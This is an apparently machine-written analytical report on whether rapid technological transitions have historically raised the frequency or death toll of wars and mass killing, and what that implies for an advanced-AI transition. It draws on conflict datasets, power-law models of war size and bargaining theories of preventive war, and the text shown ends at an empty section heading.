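# War, Mass Killing and Terrorism During Technological Transitions: Historical Precedents and Their Implications for Advanced AI

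## What the question is and how history can answer it

A technological transition is a period in which a new technology or group of technologies changes how a society produces, communicates or fights. The printing press, steam power and the atomic bomb each caused one. Advanced AI, meaning AI able to do most intellectual work at or above the level of skilled people, would cause another. Some past transitions coincided with world war, revolution or genocide, while others passed with little bloodshed. Transition-period violence means war, mass killing, political violence or terrorism during such a period, whether or not the technology contributed to it.

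This report tests the claim that rapid technological change raises the chance or scale of mass killing, and that a period of advanced AI may therefore be unusually violent. Owen Cotton-Barratt's *AI takeoff and nuclear war* (2024) contains one version of the claim, in which AI automates scientific research and military technology then changes so fast that some of the conditions behind the present peace between nuclear powers disappear. Cotton-Barratt also allows that, from a distant enough outside view, rapid AI progress might as easily cut the risk tenfold as raise it. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* rates war that involves or follows from transformative AI as high in severity and moderate in plausibility, and notes that war has more precedent than a takeover by AI systems. We can check the claim against that precedent. The claim concerns violence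 by people, states and groups, and whether AI systems might attack humanity on their own is a separate question.

### How often, and how many

"More violent" can mean that conflicts, campaigns and attacks break out more often, or that each kills more people. The expected yearly death toll is the expected number of events multiplied by the average number of deaths in each, so a technology can reduce one of these and still raise the death toll by increasing the other. If a new weapon halved the number of wars but made each ten times as deadly, five times as many people would die, yet a historian who counted only wars would conclude that violence had fallen.

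Recent counts of conflicts and deaths also diverge. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), a Swedish research project that tracks organized violence worldwide, recorded 65 conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, the most since its records began in 1946, according to Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026). Organized violence killed about 244,600 people that year. That toll was very high, but 1994, the year of the genocide in Rwanda, had more deaths and fewer such conflicts. The war between Russia and Ukraine alone accounted for about 62% of the battle deaths in 2025.

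In this report, a mass-casualty event is a conflict, campaign or attack that kills at least 1,000 people. Researchers also use other thresholds. For example, the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) classifies a conflict as an armed conflict if it causes at least 25 battle-related deaths in a calendar year, and as a war if it causes at least 1,000. UCDP's definition of arms includes sticks, stones and fire as well as manufactured weapons, which helps in comparing periods with very different technology.

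Much confusion in this field comes from adding up different kinds of death. Lacina and Gleditsch (2005), in *Monitoring Trends in Global Combat*, complained that scholars and journalists compare figures for combatant deaths, battle deaths and war deaths as if they measured the same thing. Battle deaths are deaths of soldiers and civilians caused directly by fighting. Pettersson (2026), in *UCDP Battle-related Deaths Dataset Codebook*, includes civilians killed in crossfire or in the bombardment of a city, but not those killed in attacks aimed only at civilians.

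Those attacks are one-sided violence, the deliberate killing of unarmed civilians by a government or an organized group. UCDP recorded about 76,500 such deaths in 2025, more than five times the figure for 2024, largely because of massacres around the Sudanese city of El Fasher. The *UCDP One-sided Violence Codebook* (Pettersson, 2026) excludes killings in custody, so the data leave out villagers whom a government imprisons before killing them.

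Indirect deaths are deaths from famine, disease and displacement caused by a conflict or policy. They can outnumber direct deaths. The Igarapé Institute (2015), a Brazilian think tank, put violent deaths in armed conflict at up to 180,000 a year and indirect deaths at 200,000 or more. Most researchers leave out indirect deaths because they are hard to attribute.

Our World in Data's *How major sources collect data on conflicts and conflict deaths* compares the main datasets. Anyone who wants to follow violence across several transitions has to move between them, and the meaning of "deaths" changes on the way:

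| Dataset | Years | Smallest conflict included | Deaths included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict Catalog | 1400–2000 | 32 deaths in a year | Combatants and civilians; fighting, disease and starvation |
| Project Mars | 1800–2011 | 500 deaths | Combatants; fighting only |
| Correlates of War (war data) | 1816–2014 at the latest | 1,000 deaths in a year | Combatants; fighting, disease and starvation |
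| Peace Research Institute Oslo | 1946–2008 | 25 deaths in a year | Combatants and civilians; fighting only |
| UCDP | 1989 onward | 25 deaths in a year | Combatants and civilians; direct violence only |

This table has no row for peacetime famines caused by government policy, although they are among the worst things that have happened during industrialization. Media coverage also affects the count, because UCDP's researchers work largely from news agencies, local media and, lately, social media, and they acknowledge that many events never reach the press. A transition in communications could therefore raise the recorded toll even if no more people died.

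### Four roles for technology

A new technology can be related to an outbreak of violence in four ways. It is a cause when the violence would not have happened without it, as when leaders attack because they believe new weapons will bring a quick and easy victory. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* describes this pattern as common in history. The technology is a trigger when it sets off a conflict that other grievances had already made likely, as the greased cartridges of the new Enfield rifle did in the Indian rebellion of 1857. It is an amplifier when the conflict would have happened anyway but the technology makes it deadlier, as heavy artillery and machine guns did in the First World War. Or it is a coincidence, as when the Korean War began while television was spreading through American homes.

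We can distinguish causes, triggers and amplifiers by imagining the same episode without the technology. If the technology was a cause, the war would not have happened. If it was a trigger, the war might only have come later, over something else. If it was an amplifier, the war would still have happened, but fewer people would have died. Causes and triggers therefore affect how often violence breaks out, while amplifiers affect how many people die. Nobody can test what would have happened without the technology, and much of the disagreement about particular wars is about exactly that.

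### Arguing from precedent

An easy mistake is to study only the transitions that turned violent and look for what they have in common. Even if every revolution in a sample followed a burst of new technology, that would be no evidence that technology raises the risk until someone counted the countries that had the same burst and no revolution. Geddes, in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, examined this mistake in political science, where scholars interested in revolutions would typically study only revolutions. Geddes retested the arguments of three well-regarded studies on cases chosen without regard to the outcome, and the conclusions changed in all three.

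Peaceful cases are hard to include, as a well-known argument about China and the United States shows. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File*, from a Harvard project led by the political scientist Graham Allison, lists sixteen cases over five hundred years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one. Twelve ended in war. In the Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology*, the project's researchers respond to the charge of selection bias by saying that they looked for every case, not a sample, so there was no selection to be biased.

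Chan (2021), in *Why Thucydides' Trap Misinforms Sino-American Relations*, rejects the list as arbitrary. Germany's economy overtook Russia's, Japan's overtook those of Britain, France and Germany, and China's has since overtaken those of all five countries, in each case without war. Counting each of these as a case adds nine peaceful ones and lowers the share ending in war from 75% to 48%. But Chan also notes that the list omits the two Opium Wars and the Spanish-American War, and adding these three raises the share to 54%. The percentage depends so much on which cases are included that it is hard to put much weight on it.

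A complete list needs a rule for what belongs on it, and the Belfer Center concedes that no agreed measure of national power exists. Its researchers relied instead on the judgment of leading historians. That seems reasonable, but historians probably write more about rivalries that ended in war, and if so, the outcome of a rivalry still affects whether it makes the list.

Even a perfect list of technological transitions would be short. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Some of those works note that nuclear weapons arrived only once and that no one can observe what would have happened without them. The available cases are also not independent of one another. The Second World War grew partly out of the First, so the two wars provide less evidence than two independent cases would.

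Hatz still defends the analogy because it supplies concepts, warnings about what fails, and a wider sense of what governments might agree to, none of which requires AI to resemble the bomb closely. This is a persuasive defence of borrowing ideas, but it does not justify borrowing probabilities, because a single case cannot yield a rate. A single case can show the steps between a technology and a death toll, which is the main reason to study mechanisms rather than simply count transitions. Levy, in *Case Studies*, includes the study of such steps, known as process tracing, among the designs for developing causal explanations.

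Overlap in time is also weak evidence that a technology caused a war. Some important technology is nearly always spreading, so nearly every war falls within a transition. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) dates the Industrial Revolution to the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, a period that includes the Napoleonic Wars and the American Civil War. To show that technology mattered, a researcher has to compare it with other possible causes. For wars between states, Chan lists arms races, old rivalries, rigid alliances and shared borders, and suspects that these multiply one another's effects. War can also drive technological change, as the Second World War did when it led to the development of the atomic bomb.

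The bomb also shows how much a transition's start date matters. Physicists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and the first test took place in 1945. A nuclear transition that starts with the discovery includes the deadliest war in history, but one that starts after Japan's surrender includes no war on that scale. The end date is just as open to choice, since Makrehchi gives none for the nuclear case and notes that the printing press took decades to spread and to come under any kind of governance. Anyone with a conclusion in mind can therefore choose dates to fit it. The best protection is to fix the dates on technological grounds before looking at the deaths, and then to check whether the result holds for other reasonable dates.

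### How fast AI might spread

The same uncertainty about dates applies to AI, though most of this transition still lies ahead. As of December 2026, the best AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of the research there. More than a billion people use AI in some form.

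People who expect a fast transition mainly point to AI's effect on research. If AI speeds up its own development and science in general, changes that once took generations could arrive within a few years. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* rests on this premise. A scenario in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, published by Marine Corps University, has some societies making a century of progress in several years, alongside an "AI Cold War". The scenario illustrates the speed these people have in mind, but it is not a forecast.

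The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform society slowly. In their essay "AI as Normal Technology", summarized by the Berkman Klein Center (2025), they compare AI to electricity and reject both utopian and dystopian accounts of it, but insist that "normal" does not mean unimportant. Their argument rests on diffusion, the spread of a technology from its first users to others. They argue that getting firms, hospitals and ministries to reorganize around a new method is much slower than inventing it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on the same work, Narayanan says the transformative effects will unfold "over decades". Farrell and Shalizi (2026) express a related scepticism in *AI as Social Technology*, mocking writers who treat AI as a philosopher's stone that will dissolve human institutions.

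*AI is Not Normal Technology* reasonably replies that gradual early effects would not show that AI belongs in the same class as earlier technologies. The evidence so far does not settle this. AI capabilities have advanced very fast, which counts against predictions that the inventions themselves would come slowly. But a mathematical proof by AI is weak evidence about how soon an army or a court system will work differently, and Narayanan and Kapoor are mostly talking about that kind of diffusion. Makrehchi proposes a usable test, which is whether labor markets, schools and the law adapt within years or are overwhelmed within months.

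How long the transition to advanced AI lasts affects which precedents are relevant, whether or not speed itself adds to the danger. A transition that lasts decades looks more like industrialization, when people lost their livelihoods and power shifted between nations over long periods. One that lasts a few years looks more like 1938 to 1945, when a handful of governments had to make decisions about the atomic bomb, which few people understood.

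Technological change could lead to mass death between states by shifting power so that one side is tempted to strike early, by giving some armies new weapons before others, or by making any war deadlier through industrial methods. Nuclear weapons may act as a restraint. Within societies, it could lead to mass death when people lose their livelihoods, when governments force the pace of industrialization, or when new media make it easier to mobilize killers. Technology can also increase the threat of terrorism by putting more destructive means within reach of small groups.

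## Whether violence has risen during past technological transitions

These mechanisms would matter little if wars were no more frequent or deadly during fast technological change than at other times. Periods without such change are too rare to serve as a comparison, so the test has to be indirect. The past two centuries brought railways, electricity, aircraft, nuclear weapons and computers. If such transitions strongly affect violence, the frequency or size of wars should have changed during that time.

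### Richardson's model

Lewis Fry Richardson (1881–1953), a British meteorologist, built a model that researchers can use as a baseline for detecting a shift in violence. In the first of its two parts, which covers timing, wars begin at random at a constant average rate, so the chance of a new war is the same every year, whatever happened the year before. Statisticians call this a Poisson process, and it still produces clusters of wars and long gaps by chance alone.

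The other part concerns size. War sizes follow a power law, which means that the probability of a war killing *x* people is proportional to *x* raised to a negative power:

Pr(*x*) ∝ *x*^(−α), for every *x* above some minimum size

A larger α makes big wars rarer. If α is 1.5, wars that kill at least ten times as many people are only about three times as rare, and wars at least a hundred times as deadly are only ten times as rare.

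Such a distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few extreme events account for most of the total. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) illustrates this with an imaginary United States in which heights follow a power law but the average is still 1.7 metres. Some 180 million Americans would be 17 centimetres tall, 10,000 would be as tall as a giraffe, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Anyone measuring them in random order would find long runs of tiny people, then a giant who abruptly changed the average.

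Wars follow a similar pattern. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) uses figures in which the median war between states since 1823 killed about 7,900 people in battle, while the Second World War killed 16.6 million. When α is below 2, the model has no finite average, so the average death toll of recorded wars keeps jumping as larger wars occur. Long runs of small wars are also normal, and each looks like a trend toward peace while it lasts.

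Clauset and colleagues attribute the extreme sizes of some wars to escalation. For wars from 1946 to 2008, they compared each year's battle deaths with the previous year's and found that tenfold and even hundredfold increases were about as likely as decreases of the same size. Civil wars tend to de-escalate once they become very large, but wars between states do not. Death tolls therefore vary so much with escalation that the effect of a new weapon is hard to identify.

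### Clauset's test

Neither of Richardson's rules changes over time, so the model assumes that no invention of the past two centuries altered how often states fight or how many people die in battle. Clauset tested it against the 95 wars between states in the Correlates of War data that began from 1823 to 2003 and found that it fit well. The sizes of wars with more than 7,061 battle deaths follow a power law with an exponent of 1.53, though smaller wars fit less well. A new war began every 1.91 years on average, and the gaps between wars look random.

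In Clauset's model, the chance of at least one war as deadly as the Second World War is 43% per century. The simulations draw war sizes from the historical list, in which one war in 95 was that deadly, with about 52 new wars per century. Using the fitted power law instead gives roughly 37%. The 43% estimate depends on a single war, which matters when projecting the rate forward.

Clauset then asked whether large wars became rarer after the Second World War, the period historians call the long peace. Large wars were those with at least 26,625 battle deaths, the deadliest quarter of the list. Nineteen began between 1823 and 1939, or one every 6.2 years, compared with five between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years.

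Clauset tested whether chance could explain the difference between the violent years of 1914–1939 and the peace after 1940. He simulated many histories, keeping each war's actual start date but drawing its size at random from the sizes of all recorded wars. About 62% of the simulated histories contained a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940, and about 11% contained a burst like that of 1914–1939, when ten large wars began. If large wars continue at their post-1940 rate, it will take about 100 more years before the long peace can be statistically distinguished from chance.

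This is weaker evidence of a constant rate than it may seem. At the period's average rate, we would expect two or three large wars in twenty years. If a technology doubled that rate, we would expect about five. But even if the rate didn't change, chance alone would produce five or more in about one twenty-year window in eight, so even a doubling that lasted a whole transition could go unnoticed. Clauset accepts that the process that produces wars may have changed, and rules out only a dramatic shift.

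Still, the record does not fit well with the idea that fast technological change reliably makes war worse. Aircraft, motor vehicles and radio spread during the burst of war in 1914–1939, but nuclear weapons, jets, television and computers spread during the quieter decades that followed. Clauset calls the overall stability a mystery. One possible explanation is that Europe grew more peaceful while wars became more common in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia, so the regional changes cancelled out.

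Conflicts between the same two states tend to cluster in time, even though the timing of conflicts worldwide looks random. *Testing the Power-Law Hypothesis of the Inter-Conflict Interval* (Okamoto, Yoshimoto and colleagues, 2023) examined 2,369 gaps between successive conflicts within the same pair of states from 1816 to 2014, counting threats and displays of force as well as wars. The gaps follow a power law from under a year up to about 55 years, which a constant rate of conflict would not produce. Two states that have just clashed are more likely to clash again soon, so a technology that sets off one conflict may indirectly lead to several.

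### Breaks around the world wars

In *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019) asked instead when the distribution of war sizes had changed, and reached a different answer. They ordered wars by start date and, without fixing any dates in advance, used an algorithm to split the list wherever the distribution seemed to change. The method penalises each extra split to reduce the chance of mistaking noise for a change. Because extreme values can mislead such methods, the researchers first ran tests on simulated data, and they placed most confidence in breaks that appeared under two different kinds of penalty.

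Breaks cluster around the 1830s, 1910, 1950 and 1994, but not every dataset shows all four. The Correlates of War data, with civil wars included, show only two, just before the First World War and just after the Second. The evidence for the 1994 break is strongest in the political scientist Kristian Skrede Gleditsch's dataset, with deaths measured as a share of world population.

The four decades between the breaks near 1910 and 1950 were exceptionally violent. Wars after 1950 were smaller than those just before, which gives some support to the long peace. But wars before 1910 were also smaller, so the breaks do not show a steady decline. The finding also contradicts Clauset less directly than it first appears to. Fagan and colleagues included civil wars, which gave them far more cases, and they used dates only to put the wars in order, so their result concerns how deadly wars were, not how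 often they began.

They offer only tentative explanations for the other two breaks, and neither explanation is technological. The early break might mark the end of the diplomatic order that followed the Napoleonic Wars, and the late one the end of the Cold War. The break near 1910 fits the arrival of industrial warfare, but armies kept their industrial weapons after 1950, so industry alone cannot explain why the violence subsided.

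Gaps in the data limit all of this work. The Taiping Rebellion, a civil war in China, was one of the deadliest conflicts of the nineteenth century. Historians commonly put its death toll at 20 million or more, including deaths from famine and disease. The Correlates of War data include only about 111,000 battle deaths for it, all from the later part of the war.

### Deaths or deaths per person

*The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), by the psychologist Steven Pinker, makes the best-known case that violence has declined, arguing that a person's chance of dying violently has fallen greatly over the centuries. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, found no such trend. They collected 565 conflicts from the past 2,000 years that each killed more than 3,000 people, and included mass killing under Stalin and Mao. Conflicts that killed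 at least five million people came 93 years apart on average, but the gaps varied enormously, so sixty years without one is very little evidence of a decline. Cirillo and Taleb concede that their data do not rule out a real change.

They also argue that the historical average understates the danger. The true average death toll of a war must be finite, because no war can kill more people than are alive, but the worst possible wars are so rare that a historical record will probably not include one. After correcting for this, they estimate that the expected toll of a major conflict is roughly two to three times the simple historical average.

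According to Fagan and colleagues, Pinker and the economist Michael Spagat replied that concluding nothing had changed would require directly comparing the years before and after the Second World War. Spagat and Stijn van Weezel later made that comparison and found a decline for some definitions of a large war but not for others. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller sided with the sceptics, arguing that states' readiness to use force has gone up and down since 1815 without falling steadily, and that wars have not become less deadly once they start.

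Much of the disagreement is about whether to divide deaths by world population. In *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020), van Weezel applied one method to 570 civil and interstate wars from 1816 to 2007, with and without this adjustment. Without it, the estimated probability of a decline never exceeded 37%. With it, the probability exceeded 66% for break dates from 1940 onward, and 1947 was the most likely date.

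Dividing war deaths by world population is meant to approximate the average person's risk of being killed. Clauset objects that this assumes violence grows in proportion to population, so that doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen deadlier. World population has grown so much since 1800 that dividing by it nearly always produces a decline, even if the wars have not changed.

Scaling death tolls to world population also magnifies the least reliable numbers. The An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China killed 13 million people by the middle estimate that Cirillo and Taleb use. Scaled to the world population of 2015, that becomes about 390 million, compared with about 230 million for the Second World War. The An Lushan estimate relies on tax censuses, and the recorded population may have fallen partly because the rebellion left fewer officials to count people.

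Absolute and per-capita death tolls are both legitimate measures and answer different questions, but the choice between them hardly matters for a transition that lasts a few decades. World population grew by about 30% between the outbreaks of the two world wars. By Cirillo and Taleb's middle estimates, the death toll rose almost fivefold, from about 15 million in the first war to 73 million in the second.

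### Injuries in the first cities

No death records survive from the rise of the first cities and states, so researchers estimate violence from skeletons. *Violence Trends in the Ancient Middle East between 12,000 and 400 BCE* (Baten, Benati and Sołtysiak, 2023) gathered evidence on 3,539 skeletons from seven countries and found that an average of 9.1% had head injuries or weapon wounds. Violence peaked between about 4500 and 3300 BCE, when the first cities and proto-states formed. It fell over the next 1,800 years and then rose again as droughts, collapsing states and expanding empires disrupted the region.

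Baten and colleagues suggest that crowding and inequality in early cities produced conflicts that the first proto-states were too weak to settle. Later states had courts, written laws and professional armies. On this reading, the dangerous period came after a social upheaval and before institutions able to manage it had developed.

Weapons explain little of the pattern. Bronze weapons became far more common in graves after 3000 BCE, just as injuries were declining, and allowing for iron weapons and mounted warfare hardly altered the results. This is weak evidence against the idea that better weapons automatically mean more violence, because Bronze Age rulers may have directed violence at foreign enemies and left the fighting to professionals.

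Researchers cannot tell from the bones why violence rose or fell, because cities, proto-states, inequality and a drier climate all arrived within the same 1,200 years. Baten and colleagues draw no causal conclusion. Researchers also cannot tell from a fractured skull whether a soldier or a neighbour struck the blow, and they cannot always distinguish an assault from an accident. The count includes injuries that people survived and misses fatal wounds that never touched bone. The sample is also uneven, with about two thirds of the skeletons from Turkey and only 65 from the Late Bronze Age.

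### Fast transitions with little mass violence

Some fast transitions were largely peaceful where they took place. Japan's economy grew by close to 10% a year from the mid-1950s to the early 1970s, and Western Europe also boomed, as cars, television and automated factories spread. Neither had a major war at home. In the United States, the share of homes with electricity roughly doubled during the 1920s, to about two thirds. That decade saw deadly racial violence, including the Tulsa massacre of 1921, but no civil war and no single mass killing of 1,000 or more people.

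The early internet is another example. About half of humanity was online by 2019. Pettersson and Öberg (2020) report in *Organized violence, 1989–2019* that organized violence killed almost 75,600 people that year, the lowest toll since the Syrian civil war broke out in 2011. The largest exception in the internet's first decades was the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, where hardly anyone had internet access at the time.

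These peaceful cases show that fast technological change is not enough on its own to bring mass violence. They are much weaker evidence on whether it makes mass violence more likely, because they were chosen for being peaceful. Geddes found the reverse mistake in studies of revolutions, which chose cases where revolutions had occurred. Neither kind of selection can show how often the outcome occurs.

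Whether violence rose during a transition also depends on which years and places are counted. American electrification began in the 1880s, and a transition dated from then includes the First World War, in which more than 100,000 Americans died. Van Weezel notes that Europe's peace during the boom after 1945 coincided with wars of decolonization in Africa and with a Cold War whose main battlefield was Asia. France fought long wars in Indochina and Algeria while its own economy was modernizing.

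The peaceful countries also had strong governments, and most people's incomes were rising. Nuclear weapons may have discouraged the great powers from fighting one another. Any of these factors might explain the calm, and none is guaranteed in the next transition.

### The figures for 2025

Recent years have been much more violent. Uppsala University counted 65 conflicts involving a state in 2025. Eight were between states, including those between Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and India and Pakistan. That was twice as many as in 2024 and the most since 1946. Thirteen of the 65 passed 1,000 battle deaths, the most since 1992. Organized violence of all kinds killed 244,600 people in 2025, more than three times as many as in 2019.

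AI probably did not cause the rise, which began in 2020, more than two years before the release of ChatGPT, and came mostly from a handful of wars. The end of one war, in Ethiopia's Tigray region, was the main reason deaths worldwide fell from 310,000 in 2022 to 154,000 in 2023, according to the initial counts in *Organized Violence 1989–2023, and the Prevalence of Organized Crime Groups*, by Davies, Engström and colleagues.

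The years from 2004 to 2025 also do not settle the argument about the long peace. Of the wars between states that began in that period, only the one in Ukraine clearly passes Clauset's threshold of 26,625 battle deaths. At the post-1940 rate, one or two such wars would be expected, and at the older rate, three or four. A single war fits the post-1940 rate better, but it would not be very surprising at the older rate.

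The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) publishes a yearly summary of Uppsala's data, and its totals for 2025 are inconsistent, partly because one of them is mislabeled. The executive summary of *Conflict Trends* (Rustad, 2026) and PRIO's press release both give about 245,000 "battle-related deaths". But the executive summary also gives 153,000 battle deaths in conflicts involving a state, 14,500 deaths in fighting between non-state groups and 76,500 from one-sided violence. These add up to 244,000, so the headline figure covers all organized violence, and nearly a third of the deaths it counts came from one-sided violence rather than battle.

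News outlets repeated the label, including DW in *'Conflict Trends': Civil wars, international fights hit high* (2026). Part of the apparent jump from earlier years' battle deaths to 245,000 comes from a change of definition.

PRIO's web page for Rustad's report gives another total, "more than 255,000", without explanation. The page has the same figures for non-state and one-sided violence as the summary, so the larger total would require about 164,000 deaths in conflicts involving a state, not the summary's 153,000. An earlier version of the data or a typing error could explain the difference. The lower total is better to use because it matches the sum of its components and Uppsala's count.

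Even Uppsala's count will probably change. Davies, Pettersson and Sollenberg first put deaths in 2024 at almost 160,000, but Semafor's *Conflicts at highest level since WWII* (2026) reports that the figure had risen to 187,000 by June 2026. Deaths in 2025 were about 50% higher than the first count for 2024, but less than a third higher than the revised count.

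## Shifts in power between states and preventive war

The history of war over two centuries is too noisy to show whether new technology makes war more likely, but individual cases can show how it might. New technology can change which states are strong, because it rarely reaches all states at the same speed. A government that expects its country to be much weaker in ten years may prefer to fight now. A war begun for this reason is a preventive war. Writers since Thucydides have blamed wars on shifts in power, but a shift alone explains little, because two states that both see it coming could negotiate instead.

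### Why states fight when they could bargain

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) tries to explain why states fight when war is wasteful and a peaceful settlement could leave both better off. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100. If they fight, one has a 60% chance of winning all of it and the other has a 40% chance, but each suffers losses worth 10. War is then worth 50 to the stronger state and 30 to the weaker one, so both would do better with any split that gives the stronger state between 50 and 70.

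No world government stops states from attacking each other, and a leader may well expect to gain more from a war than they lose. Neither fact explains why the two sides fail to agree on a split that both prefer to war. Fearon accepts that leaders can be irrational, or can enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers suffer the harm. He also finds two convincing reasons why states might fight even without such leaders.

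States may fail to reach a peaceful settlement because each side knows things about its own strength that it cannot credibly reveal. In 1904 Japan's leaders were willing to compromise with Russia, but many Russians held the Japanese military in contempt. Russia had no reason to believe Japanese claims of strength, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work. A government with a secret AI system could face the same difficulty.

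The other is a commitment problem, in which a bargain that both sides prefer to war fails because one of them will later have reason to break it. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that disputes over indivisible things, such as a throne, are also commitment problems. Two claimants could avoid a war by drawing lots, with each having the same chance of winning as in the war, if the loser could be trusted to accept the result.

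### A worked example

Suppose a declining state and a rising state dispute something worth 100 now and 300 later. A war now would decide who gets the full 400, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. The declining state would win with probability 0.6, so war now is worth 0.6 × 400 − 10 = 230 to it.

Suppose the declining state's chance of winning will soon fall to 0.3. After that, a war over the remaining 300 would be worth only 0.3 × 300 − 10 = 80 to it, and the rising state would have no reason to offer more. Even if the rising state gives up the whole 100 today, peace is worth only 180 to the declining state, so it fights. Both would do better under a lasting deal that gave 240 to the declining state and 160 to the rising state, which would get only 150 from a war. The rising state would promise this, but nobody could hold it to the promise once it was stronger.

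The outcome depends on how far the declining state's chances fall, and how suddenly:

| Declining state's chance of winning | Value of war now | Best peace on offer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls from 0.6 to 0.3 at once | 230 | 180 | War |
| Falls from 0.6 to about 0.47 at once | 230 | 230 | Could go either way |
| Falls from 0.6 to 0.55 at once | 230 | 255 | Peace |
| Falls from 0.6 to 0.5, then 0.4, then 0.3 | 230 | 240 | Peace |

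The last row divides the later 300 into three periods worth 100 each. When the second period begins, the declining state still has an even chance of winning, so a war over the remaining 300 would be worth 140 to it. The rising state will then have to offer it at least 140, and can also give it the 100 at stake today. By the same calculation, peace also holds in the later periods. The total decline is the same as in the first row, but it is slow enough for the two states to keep adjusting their bargain.

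Higher war costs make fighting now less attractive, but they also weaken the declining state's threat to fight later, which worsens the terms it can expect. The second effect partly offsets the first. After a sudden fall to 0.3, peace becomes the better choice only if war costs each side at least 140.

That figure depends on Fearon's assumption that the stronger state will later keep everything the two sides save by not fighting. Powell instead calculates the most that a rising state could credibly promise, which is everything beyond what it could get by fighting. After the large fall in the example, this raises the value of peace from 180 to 200. The declining state still fights, but war costs of 25 would now be enough to stop it. A large, sudden shift is dangerous under both assumptions, but the war costs needed to prevent fighting differ greatly.

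Powell also considers wars that destroy a share *d* of everything at stake. If both states care a great deal about the future, the declining state prefers to fight when

*D*(1 − *d*) > *d*

where *D* is the fall in its chance of winning. If war destroys 10% of what is at stake, a sudden fall of just over 11 percentage points is enough. If war destroys half, no fall is large enough, and this is one reason to expect nuclear weapons to change the calculation.

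In this model, a declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later, and it need not expect its rival to attack. Fearon's example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but controlling more of the world's oil could have given it great bargaining power. A rising state may therefore have reason to give away some of its new strength. European states that gained territory once did something similar by letting their rivals make matching gains.

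Fearon's model is more useful for identifying dangerous conditions than for predicting wars. Power is always shifting somewhere and states can never fully bind themselves to their promises, yet most pairs of states are at peace. Gartzke (1999) argues in *War Is in the Error Term* that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

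### Germany in July 1914

Germany's decision for war in 1914 is the best-known test of the argument. Russia was due to complete a large rearmament programme around 1917 and was building railways toward its western border, partly with French loans. German generals planned to defeat France in about six weeks and then turn east. Their plan relied on Russia mobilizing slowly, and the new railways would speed up its mobilization. Germany's foreign minister, Gottlieb von Jagow, later said that the chief of the general staff had urged him in the spring of 1914 to bring about a war before Russia was ready.

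Fearon points out that a stronger Russia could have harmed Germany and Austria-Hungary without attacking either, by pursuing a more aggressive policy in the Balkans. German and Austrian leaders feared that such a policy would destabilize Austria-Hungary. Russian leaders might have liked to promise restraint to avoid being attacked while Russia was still weak. But once Russia was stronger, Austria would have had little choice but to accept a more aggressive policy. Fearon considers such a deal so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing.

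This matches the model closely, but it does not show that the shift in power caused the war. At the start of the crisis, German leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would stand aside while Austria punished Serbia. A government determined to crush Russia before it was too late would have wanted Russia to fight. Germany had also passed up a better opportunity in 1905, when Russia was losing to Japan and close to revolution. Fearon concludes that fear of decline made Berlin much more willing to risk war and was one of several causes. Historians who follow Fritz Fischer go further and argue that Germany wanted the war.

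Fearon's reading seems the more cautious one, and it gives technology a partial role. Without Russia's new railways, German generals would have been in less of a hurry, but Austria would still have had its quarrel with Serbia. Railways were an old technology by 1914, and the balance of power was shifting because they were spreading through Russia, a huge country that had industrialized late.

The historian A. J. P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, believed that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Even if he was right, his claim covers only the wars that followed a fear of decline and leaves out the times when leaders had the same fear but did not fight. Geddes found the same weakness in studies of revolutions.

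### Japan in 1941

Japan's attack on the United States in December 1941 shows that a government that expects to decline quickly may start a war even if its chances of winning are poor. The United States had cut off Japan's oil that summer, and Japan had reserves for perhaps two years. Congress had also approved an enormous naval expansion in 1940. Japanese planners expected their navy to fall from about 70% of American strength in 1941 to about 30% by 1944.

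The simple model does not fit this case well. In the worked example, a state with a 0.2 chance of winning would get only 70 from war, compared with at least 100 from a peace in which the rising state gave up everything at stake today, so it should choose peace. Japan had no such offer. The American government wanted Japanese troops out of China, where Japan had been fighting since 1937, and Japan's leaders regarded withdrawal as a humiliating defeat. The failure to compromise therefore contributed as much to the war as the shift in power did. The shift came mainly from an oil embargo and a shipbuilding budget, so this case is weak evidence about the effects of new technology.

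### Rising powers and declining ones

The political scientist A. F. K. Organski introduced power transition theory in 1958, arguing that war is most likely when a dissatisfied rising state approaches the strength of the dominant one. He expected the rising state to attack, whereas in a preventive war the declining state does.

Graham Allison's list, in which 12 of 16 power transitions ended in war, is the most familiar evidence that such shifts are dangerous. Besides the problems Chan raised with its choice of cases, the list does not clearly show who started these wars or why. Germany before 1914 appears on it as a rising power challenging Britain, and Japan before 1941 as one challenging the United States. Yet both governments chose war thinking that time was against them, as German generals worried about falling behind Russia and Japanese admirals about falling behind the United States.

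A state can be rising against one rival and declining against another, so a list that names one rising state and one ruling state per case cannot be used to distinguish between the two theories. The list also does not separate sudden shifts from gradual ones, although the bargaining model suggests that this difference matters a great deal. A better test would start with every large and rapid shift in power, whether or not war followed.

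### Attacks on nuclear programmes

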